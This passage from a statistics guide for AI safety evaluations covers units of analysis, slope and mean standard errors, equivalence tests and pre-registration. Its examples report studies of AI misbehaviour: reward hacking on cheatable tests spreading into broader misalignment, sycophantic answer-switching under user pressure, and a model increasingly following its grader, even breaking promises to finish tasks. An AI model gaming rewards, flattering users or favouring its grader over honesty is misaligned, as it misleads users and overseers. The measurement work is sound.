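The error can be much larger. In a second example, two rats come from a population with a true average of 50, and a researcher measures each one ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true average. Using one average per rat gives −46 to 119, which is too wide to be useful because two rats provide very little information about rats in general.

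The unit of analysis should be the smallest thing that researchers can assign to one treatment or another. An evaluator who compares two system prompts can assign each conversation to either prompt, so the conversation is the unit. A developer who compares two training methods can only assign whole training runs, so a thousand replies from one run count as one observation of the method's effect.

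Suppose a training method produces models with an average failure rate of 10%, and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the estimate for the method, in percentage points, depends mostly on the number of runs:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 1,000 replies | 5.1 |
| 1 run, 10,000 replies | 5.0 |
| 5 runs, 200 replies each | 2.4 |
| 5 runs, 1,000 replies each | 2.3 |

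With a single run, the developer also cannot estimate the 5 points, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.9. That figure is correct for deciding whether to release this particular model.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, analysed an experiment both ways. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems whose tests it could cheat. Such cheating is called reward hacking, and learning it can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Before this training, they finetuned some of the models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

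Their main chart pools the evaluation samples from all runs in each condition, and they warn that its error bars can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to one misalignment score. The four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36, so the documents apparently made the problem worse. They got a p-value from a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences under every other way of dividing the runs. Of the 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008.

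This p-value, 0.008, is the smallest the design allows, however far apart the two groups' scores are. The minimum is 0.029 with four runs in each group and 0.1 with three, so three runs per method cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test.

The four SDF runs also appear to start from the same document-trained model, so they replicate the reinforcement learning but not the document training that the comparison is meant to assess. Repeating the document training might have produced a model that reacted differently.

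### The standard error of a mean and of a slope

In a dialogue evaluation of one model, the conversations are usually the independent units, and the turns within each one are related. Suppose each conversation has *T* turns, the score at each turn has variance *s*² across conversations, and the scores at any two turns of the same conversation have correlation *r*. If *r* = 0, a failure at one turn doesn't change the probability of failure at any other turn. If *r* = 1 and the failure rate is the same at every turn, each conversation fails either at every turn or at none.

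The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are *T* variances of *s*² and *T*(*T* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance *rs*². Dividing the total by *T*² gives the variance of one conversation's mean:

Var(mean) = *s*²[1 + (*T* − 1)*r*]/*T*.

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores. The weight of turn *t* is *wₜ* = (*t* − *t̄*)/*S*, where *S* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)². Its variance is therefore

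*s*²Σ*wₜ*² + *rs*²Σ*wₜwᵤ*,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different turns. The weights add up to zero, so the square of their total is also zero, and the second sum must equal −Σ*wₜ*². Since Σ*wₜ*² = 1/*S*, this gives

Var(slope) = *s*²(1 − *r*)/*S*.

For *n* independent conversations, the standard error is the square root of the variance divided by *n*. With 200 conversations, five turns and a failure rate of 10%, *s*² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and *S* is 10. The standard errors are:

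| Correlation between turns | Mean, points | Slope, points per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 2.03 | 0.21 |

Correlation between turns of the same conversation makes the mean less precise and the slope more precise. If the model nearly always fails on certain subjects, the mean depends heavily on how many conversations in the sample concern them. Adding more turns to the same conversations does little to correct this. The slope compares each conversation's later turns with its own earlier ones, so constant differences between conversations cancel out.

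With *r* = 0.5, going from five turns to ten lowers the standard error of the mean only from 1.64 to 1.57 points, but lowers that of the slope from 0.47 to 0.17. Keeping five turns and doubling the number of conversations lowers the two errors to 1.16 and 0.34. The longer test helps only if the trend is straight, which it was not in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy, shows how correlation affects a mean in real data. The study tested five models on questions about images, with the user insisting on a wrong answer. It applied five kinds of pressure to each question, such as simply asserting the wrong answer or claiming authority, so each question has five related scores, like a conversation with five turns.

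When the pressure came in the same message as the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 40.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 35.7% to 44.4%. Islam and colleagues computed the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each drawn question together, and recalculates the rate. The published percentages correspond to 285 questions, or 1,425 replies. If these replies were independent, the interval would be 37.5% to 42.6%. The difference in width implies a correlation of about 0.5 between replies to the same question.

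The formula for the slope also assumes that scores from any two turns are equally correlated, however far apart the turns are. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.7 between neighbouring turns and falls to 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24 at greater distances. The average correlation is still about 0.5, and the standard error of the mean is almost unchanged at 1.66 points. But the standard error of the slope rises to 0.67 points per turn, the same as with no correlation, because scores that drift gradually can look like a trend.

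Evaluators can avoid these assumptions by calculating a slope for each of the 200 conversations and dividing the standard deviation of the slopes by √200. This gives a standard error for the mean slope that is valid for any pattern of correlation within conversations, as long as the conversations are independent of each other.

### Why a few checkpoints give little information about a trend

Evaluations over checkpoints often produce only one series. For example, the slope of +2.5 points per stage for OLMo 3's Instruct branch on AILuminate comes from three checkpoints. There are at least two ways to calculate an interval for this slope.

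One interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, with the three checkpoints held fixed. With 1,200 prompts, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly +1.5 to +3.5. This interval shows whether the last checkpoint is less safe than the first on prompts of this kind.

The other measures how far the three rates lie from a straight line and treats these deviations as random. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the random variation, so the interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side instead of about two, from −9.2 to +14.2 points per stage. Neither interval accounts for how the results might vary if the developers trained OLMo 3 again.

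A permutation test also needs more than a few checkpoints. As with the Mann-Kendall test, a failure rate that rises at every checkpoint gives p = 0.083 with four checkpoints and 0.017 with five.

Even the p-value of 0.017 is too low. The permutation test treats every order as equally likely when there is no real trend, but in a training run accidental changes can accumulate from one checkpoint to the next. If each stretch of training is equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate, independently of the others, the chance that all four changes between five checkpoints go the same way is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. With four checkpoints it is 0.25.

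Training can also stop changing the model. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, reinforcement learning compared the rewards of several attempts at each problem. Once the model cheated on nearly every attempt, the rewards were nearly the same and the updates almost disappeared. Misalignment in the SDF runs stayed flat from that point on. Ten more checkpoints would measure almost the same model, so they would make the estimate of its failure rate more precise but add hardly any information about how training changes it.

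To learn about a training method, the developer can repeat the training and calculate one slope per run. If the method had no systematic effect, the slopes of six runs would all have the same sign with probability 2/64, or about 0.03, and the slopes of five runs with probability 0.06. A test that uses the sizes of the slopes may need fewer runs, but with so few it relies heavily on assumptions about how the slopes are distributed.

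### Two stages or one mixed model

Matthews and colleagues recommended a two-stage method, which calculates a slope for each conversation and then compares the slopes. The main alternative is a mixed-effects model, which analyses all the scores at once. It has fixed effects, such as the average change per turn, and random effects, which allow individual conversations or test items to differ from the average. Arif and colleagues used this type of model for conversations with children, with a random effect for each conversation's overall level.

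Islam and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic regression to their sycophancy results. The fixed effects are the model, the set of questions, the kind of pressure, and whether the pressure came with the question or at turn 2, after the model had answered. A random effect for each question allows some questions to produce more sycophancy than others.

They also included interactions, which let the effect of the setting differ between models, question sets and kinds of pressure. The average rate of sycophantic answers across the five models fell from 39.4% to 36.8% between the settings. But Claude's rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%, while Grok 4.2's fell from 36.9% to 10.8%. A regression without interactions would have shown only a small average improvement, which doesn't match the change in either model.

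Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues (2012), in *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data*, compared the two approaches on simulated data. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of many designs, with 5, 10 or 20 measurements per subject. In some of the designs, neighbouring measurements had correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.7. These are the results when there was no real trend, with 50 subjects per group. A valid test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time:

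| Measurements per subject | Two-stage slope | Mixed model that ignores the correlation between neighbours | Mixed model that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 25.7% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 36.0% | 4.5% |

The faulty mixed model had a random effect for each subject's overall level, but neither this nor adding more subjects solved the problem. Arif and colleagues' model has the same structure, so it could give p-values that are too small if neighbouring turns resemble each other more than distant ones.

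The two-stage method detected real trends almost as often as the correct mixed model did. For example, with ten measurements, 30 subjects per group and correlated errors, the two-stage method detected one trend 76% of the time and the mixed model detected it 82% of the time. Vossoughi and colleagues recommend the two-stage method as the first choice when there are many measurements or few subjects. Their simulations used continuous scores with a linear trend and no missing data. Pass/fail scores from conversations of different lengths meet none of these conditions, and the case for a mixed model is stronger there.

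Mixed models can also separate sources of variation. This matters because an evaluator may want to know a model's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts or on all prompts of that kind. Keller and colleagues call the corresponding quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the other 90. Its failure rate on this set will be exactly 10% every time the test is repeated. As an estimate for all similar prompts, however, the 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, because another 100 prompts might include 7 or 13 that cause failures.

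NIST's *New Report* summarizes a comparison of three ways to calculate confidence intervals for models' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions. Running each question several times makes those intervals narrower, and fitting a mixed model narrows them further but requires more assumptions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

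If an evaluator gives the same prompts to two checkpoints, an increase in failures may be certain for those prompts but not for others. Keeman and Keeman's 70 conversations per model came from 14 scenarios, so for claims about emotional support in general, their sample size is closer to 14 than to 70.

*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI (2025), extends mixed models to several levels, with repeated replies grouped by test item, items by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. Miller had already criticised evaluators, in a 2024 paper on error bars, for simply declaring the model with the highest average the best. The usual remedy is a t-test on averages, but Luettgau and colleagues object that it needs 20 to 30 data points per group and cannot represent all these levels.

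Partial pooling estimates the rate for each group using data from the other groups as well as its own. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 5 prompts about poisons, while its failure rate in other categories is around 10%. If the other categories carry as much weight as 20 extra prompts with 2 failures, the estimate for poisons is 5 out of 25, or 20%, instead of 60%. This keeps evaluators from overreacting to five prompts. But if the model really is dangerous when asked about poisons, partial pooling understates the problem until there are more data. Evaluators should therefore also report the raw counts for such a category and test more prompts from it.

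Luettgau and colleagues also argue that averaging data before analysis discards variation and can make the results overconfident. This is true if the analyst treats the averages as exact or ignores that some are based on much more data than others. It is not a strong objection to the two-stage method when every conversation has the same number of turns, because random variation in the replies also makes the slopes vary between conversations, and the standard error includes this variation.

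### The probability that a behaviour has increased

HiBayES uses Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value after seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for decisions about thresholds. If the limit is 25%, the probability that the true rate is above it is more informative than a strict cutoff, since it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous.

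In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used posterior probabilities to compare four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training.

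For each test, the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. For instance, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write different code. The researchers measured the gap between the copies in the log-odds of using double quotes. They repeated this for three features of coding style and six pairs of authorities, making 36 trained copies per checkpoint, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

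To see if the gap had grown, they started from a flat prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. If a copy shows the feature in *k* out of *n* replies, the posterior for its rate is then a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. A computer draws random rates from these distributions, calculates the early and late gaps, and records which is larger. The share of draws with a larger late gap is the posterior probability that the gap grew. Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the results were:

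| Pair of authorities | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

A probability of 0.5 would mean the data favour neither direction. The 0.980 for users and EU law looks almost as strong as the results for the grader, although that gap changed relatively little. With thousands of replies, even a small change can be nearly certain, so an evaluator has to report the size of the change as well. With a flat prior and this much data, the probability is close to one minus a one-sided p-value, so 0.980 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

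The size of the change was clearest in a related test of honesty, where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. Copies of the early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each rate is based on about 300 replies, which gives this 62-point increase a standard error of about 4.5 points.

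These probabilities account only for random variation in the replies. The gaps for each pair of authorities come from six trained copies per checkpoint, and retraining them could have changed the gaps. The increase appeared in all three pairs that include the grader, so it is less likely to be an accident of training. But all four checkpoints come from a single run, so even a probability of 1.000 applies only to that run, not to reinforcement learning in general.

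### "No trend detected" and "no trend"

When an estimated slope does not differ significantly from zero, the true slope may be close to zero, or the test may have been too small to detect a trend. With 200 conversations, five turns and uncorrelated scores, the standard error was 0.67 points per turn. If the estimated slope is exactly zero, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.1, so the failure rate could still be rising by as much as 1.1 points per turn, or 4.4 points between turn 1 and turn 5.

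An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a trend large enough to matter. It requires an equivalence margin, the largest slope that would be too small to matter, which the evaluator should fix in advance. The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test checks that the slope is above the negative margin, and the other that it is below the positive margin. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins. With a margin of 1.5 points per turn, for example:

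| Estimated slope | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | −1.1 to +1.1 | No trend large enough to matter |
| 0 | 1.50 | −2.5 to +2.5 | Undecided |
| +1 | 0.20 | +0.7 to +1.3 | A real trend, but too small to matter |
| +4 | 0.67 | +2.9 to +5.1 | A trend large enough to matter |

The results in the first two rows would both be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test. A developer who only needs to rule out a deterioration can skip the test against the negative margin and check only the upper end of the interval.

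Comparing two checkpoints' intervals by eye is not a substitute for computing the interval for their difference. Luettgau and colleagues' table of methods suggests inferring a difference when two intervals do not overlap and equivalence when they overlap fully. But failure rates of 10% and 13%, each with a standard error of 0.95 points, have overlapping 95% intervals, even though the interval for their difference, +0.4 to +5.6 points, excludes zero. Full overlap does not establish equivalence either, because two intervals can overlap fully when both are very wide from lack of data.

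Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, applied equivalence tests to changes during training. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and measured how this affected other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and giving truthful answers. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they classified each combination of model and measure as equivalent to the original model, shifted, or indeterminate:

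| Training method | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 3 | 10 |

Without the third category, a reader might have counted the ten indeterminate results for reinforcement learning as evidence that it is harmless. But the same 5-point margin is much harder to meet on a small test. If a model fails half the time before and after training, and the analysis treats the two results as independent, the test needs about 540 items for the 90% interval to fit within the margin, even when the observed change is zero. Some of the tests had only 150 or 250 items, while one had more than 58,000. An indeterminate result on a small test may therefore reflect the number of items more than the model's behavior.

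The average size of the changes, 4.96 points for supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 for reinforcement learning, also includes random variation, because Elcock and colleagues averaged absolute values and chance increases and decreases therefore do not cancel out. On a 250-item test with a failure rate of 10%, two results from an unchanged model would differ by about 2 points on average. Part of the 1.53 points could therefore be noise, but noise would not explain the 4.96 points for supervised fine-tuning.

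They also tested intermediate checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. One model's instruction-following score was 7.4 points below its starting value at the first checkpoint tested and 11.8 points below at the last. The further 4.4-point decline is less certain than the overall decline. With 541 test items, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 50% is about 3 points, though comparing results item by item could reduce it.

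Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so "equivalent" applies only to the model from that run. A second run with a different seed could have been outside the margin. The contrast between the two methods is better supported because it is based on four models and two tasks.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a large trend. If conversations have five turns, the failure rate is 10% at every turn and scores are uncorrelated across turns, an evaluator needs about 3,100 conversations for an 80% chance of showing that the rate rises or falls by less than 0.5 percentage points per turn. If the correlation between turns is 0.5, half as many are enough.

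## Fixing the metric before the data are seen

An equivalence margin is useful only if the evaluator sets it before seeing the results, because a large enough margin makes any slope look harmless. The evaluator also needs to choose the summary measure, the first occasion and the horizontal axis beforehand. Researchers can prove they made these choices in advance by pre-registering the study, which means filing a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses, metrics and planned analysis before they collect the data.

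*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how the practice spread from clinical trials to psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015, a large project repeated a set of psychology experiments and found significant results in only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the original studies. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This fits the view that selective analysis had inflated earlier findings, although researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways.

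Pre-registration separates tests from exploration. If the evaluator chose the metric beforehand, a p-value or confidence interval keeps its usual meaning. The same data can't independently confirm a pattern that led the evaluator to choose the metric. A registered metric can still be the wrong one. If a developer wants to know which of two models does less harm but registers the slope, the analysis will reliably compare how fast harm changes in each model, but not how much harm each does.

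### Why cheap tests make selective analysis easy

Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and metrics are mostly fixed. Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments on language models are cheap to rerun and also leave researchers many choices. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the prompt, model version, temperature, number of retries and treatment of refusals. The published paper usually describes only the version the researcher kept.

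To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The index ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

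A researcher could therefore have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent human-like anchoring, or picked other versions and reported none. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and between questions rather than arbitrary choices. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration of how far selective reporting could distort a result. It does not measure how often researchers report selectively.

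A chart that shows the result of every reasonable version of an analysis, sorted by size, is called a specification curve. The idea also works for a series of checkpoints. For the Instruct branch of OLMo 3, an evaluator could use either of two prompt collections and could include or leave out the base model, which gives four slopes:

| First checkpoint | Prompt collection | Slope, points per stage |
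|---|---|---|
| Base model | SORRY-Bench | −10.3 |
| Base model | AILuminate | −7.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | SORRY-Bench | +0.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | AILuminate | +2.5 |

Leaving out the base model reverses the slope's sign on SORRY-Bench too, while changing the prompt collection moves the slope by only two or three points. An evaluator who sees this table before choosing where to start can defend either conclusion. A slope that includes the base model measures whether training as a whole made the model safer, while one that leaves it out measures whether the later stages did.

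### What to put on record

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering experiments on AI models. The researcher records the exact model version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt. For the main analysis, the researcher names the outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and states how to handle refusals and malformed replies. If a language model scores the replies, the researcher also records its version and instructions.

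The template also covers pilot tests. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one has done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. The researcher also confirms that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that someone could still run the whole experiment first, register the version that worked and lie about it. She argues that a dated record makes such a lie riskier, especially if the researcher must also share the raw replies and code.

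This problem needs extra attention with checkpoints, because they often exist long before the evaluation. The developer may already have run similar tests on them, so even when writing a new plan, an evaluator should list any earlier results he or she has seen.

The template also allows plans that depend on early results, provided the researcher writes the rule down first. For example, an evaluator could specify that if more than 90% of replies in a pilot fail at turn 1, the main test will use milder prompts so that the failure rate can still rise.

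Some researchers prefer to publish their code, since anyone can then rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that this makes the final version reproducible but does not reveal the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

### A pre-registered safety study

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied these methods to a safety evaluation with 60,112 scored replies. A scaffold is software that controls how a model works on a task, for example by giving it tools or calling it several times. Gringras tested six models without a scaffold and with three kinds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal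 of harmless requests.

Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Across all four tests, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each raised the failure rate by about 0.8 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals were within the margin. Map-reduce raised the failure rate by 7.3 points.

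The combined figure for the multi-agent scaffold hides large changes in both directions:

| Test | Change in failure rate, points |
|---|---|
| Social bias | +7.6 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | +0.5 |
| Sycophancy | −2.1 |
| Truthfulness | −4.1 |

The registered margin therefore supports a claim about the average of these four tests, but a developer who cares about the bias test would be wrong to treat the scaffold as harmless. The additional failures behind the +7.6 came from questions whose answer was in the accompanying text, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions that the text left open.

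A trend test in the registered plan had a similar weakness. Gringras ranked the four conditions by complexity and tested whether failures rose along the ranking. The result was highly significant. A straight line through the four failure rates (24.1%, 24.9%, 25.0% and 31.4%) rises by 2.2 points per level, but nearly all of the increase comes at the last step. Gringras recognised this and described the pattern as a threshold.

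Gringras also registered the wrong test items. The original plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. He added 500 real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the original ones as a non-safety comparison. If he had kept strictly to the first plan, he would have reported factual knowledge as a preregistered sycophancy result.

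The published log of deviations has nine entries. Four are resolved, meaning the final analysis follows the plan on those points. The other five include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model, and a reply-length limit that a configuration error left too low for the scaffolds. The log lets readers judge whether each change could have affected the result.

### What a specification curve can miss

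Gringras's plan listed 29 analysis choices that had reasonable alternatives. The main specification curve varies three of them: which tests to include, which models to include, and whether to count unreadable answers as failures or leave them out. Map-reduce significantly increased failures in all 18 combinations. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15, and ReAct in 12. A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices. Map-reduce appears in 256 of its 384 combinations and significantly increased failures in 233 of those 256.

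This is good evidence that the map-reduce result does not depend on those particular choices, but it is much weaker evidence about the choices that stayed fixed. The main curve does not vary the scoring method, which mattered a great deal in another part of the study. There, Gringras compared a language-model judge with a keyword scorer that looks for typical refusal phrases. By his count, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings he checked.

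In one case, the keyword scorer flagged 39.3% of the intermediate steps as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. In another, a 28.6-point fall in agreement between models disappeared. A third finding changed from −14.2 to +3.6 points. The fourth is a weaker example because Gringras describes that finding as "refined", not reversed.

An earlier version of the study used the keyword scorer. This was a visible departure from the registered plan because the plan had named the language-model judge, which the current version uses.

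A specification curve also can't reveal a mistake that affects every version of the analysis. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, Gringras's code looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer. When a reply began with "I can determine that", the code recorded the answer as "I". This produced a false gap of 48 points between two products. Gringras found the error by reading the replies, and correcting the code reduced the gap to 15 points.

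### A model entry for a repeated evaluation

Neither Vaccaro nor Gringras follows a behaviour over checkpoints or turns. An evaluator who does so has several more choices to fix, such as the spacing of the occasions and what to do when a conversation ends early. Here is an invented entry for a developer who is deciding whether to replace its current model with a new one in a service that answers questions about medication:

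| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Difference between the two models' average failure rates over five turns, for scenarios like those in the test, if every user stays for all five |
| Primary metric | For each scenario *i*, *dᵢ* = share of the new model's five replies that fail − share of the current model's five replies that fail. *D* is the mean of *dᵢ* over all scenarios. A positive *D* means that the new model is worse. |
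| Scale | Percentage points |
| Occasions | Model replies 1 to 5, with equal weight |
| First occasion | Included, because users read the first reply too |
| Early endings | The test continues after a failure. After a technical error, the scenario runs once more from the start. If it fails again, the evaluator removes it for both models and reports how many were removed. |
| Unit of analysis | The scenario: 800 scenarios with fixed user messages, each run once with each model |
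| Judge | Exact model version, settings and full rubric. If the judge changes, the new one scores all replies again. |
| Margin | +3 points |
| Decision rule | Replace the current model only if the upper end of the 90% interval for *D* is below +3 |
| Secondary metrics | Difference in slope, any-turn failure rate and failure rate at turn 1, all reported with intervals. They do not change the decision. |
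| Urgent findings | Any reply that recommends a lethal dose goes to the safety team the same day |

The evaluator can check before the test whether 800 scenarios are enough. If both models fail 10% of the time and the scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of *D* is about 1.2 points. A new model that is as safe as the current one would pass about 83% of the time, while one that is 3 points worse would pass about 5% of the time. With 200 scenarios, the equally safe model would pass 36% of the time. These figures assume the two models' results are independent, so using the same scenarios for both should raise the equally safe model's chance of passing somewhat.

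Some fields contain value judgements that statistics can't settle. The 3-point margin means the developer will accept up to 3 more failures per 100 replies, and someone has to justify that number. With equal weights, a failure at turn 5 counts as much as one at turn 1. If most users leave after two turns, the developer may want weights that reflect this, and should write them into the formula for *dᵢ*.

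For checkpoints, the entry would also state which training steps to test, which checkpoint is the baseline, and whether the horizontal axis is the step count or its logarithm. For a claim about a training method, it would include the number of training runs.

An evaluator who can't decide between several reasonable versions can register all of them, with a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro suggests rules such as reporting the worst case. A developer could require *D* to be below the margin with each of two judges. This makes it harder for the new model to pass, but the result no longer depends on which judge the evaluator chose.

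### When the registered metric misses the main result

Models A and C from the earlier example, which fail 10% and 30% of the time at every turn, show how a registered plan can go wrong. Suppose the evaluator was worried about long conversations and registered only the difference in slope, with an equivalence margin of ±1.5 points per turn. With 200 conversations per model and a correlation of 0.5 between turns, the 90% interval for the difference would be about −1.4 to +1.4 if the observed slopes are equal. The models would pass the registered equivalence test, although C fails three times as often as A.

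The evaluator could report only the registered result. This would follow the plan, but a reader choosing a model could easily take "equivalent" to mean "equally safe". Omitting such a large difference in failures because nobody planned to look for it would defeat the purpose of a safety evaluation.

Or the evaluator could replace the slope with the mean and present the mean as if it had been the primary metric all along. In this case the conclusion would be correct, but readers could not know that the evaluator chose the mean after seeing the data, or how many other summaries the evaluator tried first. They would also miss the real finding that neither model gets worse as the conversation continues. An evaluator who does this whenever the planned metric is disappointing will eventually report a difference that is due only to chance.

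The best course is to report the registered result first and then the difference in level, stating clearly that the second comparison was not in the plan. The evaluator can then register the mean as the primary metric of a new test and run it on new conversations. Such a test is easy to run, and it can be small because the difference is so large. With 50 new conversations per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the test would detect a true difference of 20 points about nine times out of ten.

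The new test needs new scenarios as well as new replies, so that the result does not depend on the original prompts. Gringras registered a second phase that was supposed to use a fresh sample, but all 600 of its items were also in the main data set. He presents its results as descriptive, not confirmatory.

An exploratory result can still be strong evidence, because "exploratory" only describes how the evaluator chose the metric. In the first test, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 3 points, so it is far too large to be explained by choosing the luckiest of a handful of summaries. A developer would be right to hold back model C while the second test runs. A 5-point difference with the same standard error would be much weaker evidence, because an evaluator who looks at several summaries could quite easily find one like it by chance.

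The evaluator could have avoided the problem by listing the mean as a secondary metric in the plan, so that nobody would have had to wonder why it appeared in the results. Level and trend can disagree on the same data, so any registered plan that uses one as its primary metric should include the other as a secondary metric.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Medical research shows that registration alone does not stop researchers from changing their metrics. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015, and compared each article with the protocol or registry entry that predated the trial. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

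The articles correctly reported 74 of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes (76%) and 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, about five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct, so these figures cover only undeclared changes.

Some undeclared changes may be harmless, such as dropping a measurement that proved impractical. But an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies that checked whether switching outcomes affected the significance of the published results. In half of the trials, switching favoured significant outcomes. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes researchers had measured.

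Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Some editors did not seem to understand that the guideline allows researchers to change an outcome as long as they say so. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had started and reported both as unplanned.

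These results come from a short period at five journals, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, least of all to AI evaluations. But they show that someone has to compare the final report with the plan. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial, partly because the trials had many outcomes and the documents described them in different words. A plan with one primary metric, written as a formula, would be much quicker to check. A developer could assign the comparison to somebody outside the evaluation team.

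### Fast releases and unexpected hazards

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need pre-registration more than expensive ones, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. She is responding to the objection that registration is pointless or too slow for such quick experiments, and quotes a 2023 paper by Horton and colleagues, who could see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She compares these experiments to reviews of existing studies, where registration is now widely accepted even though researchers can also reanalyse the data endlessly at almost no cost.

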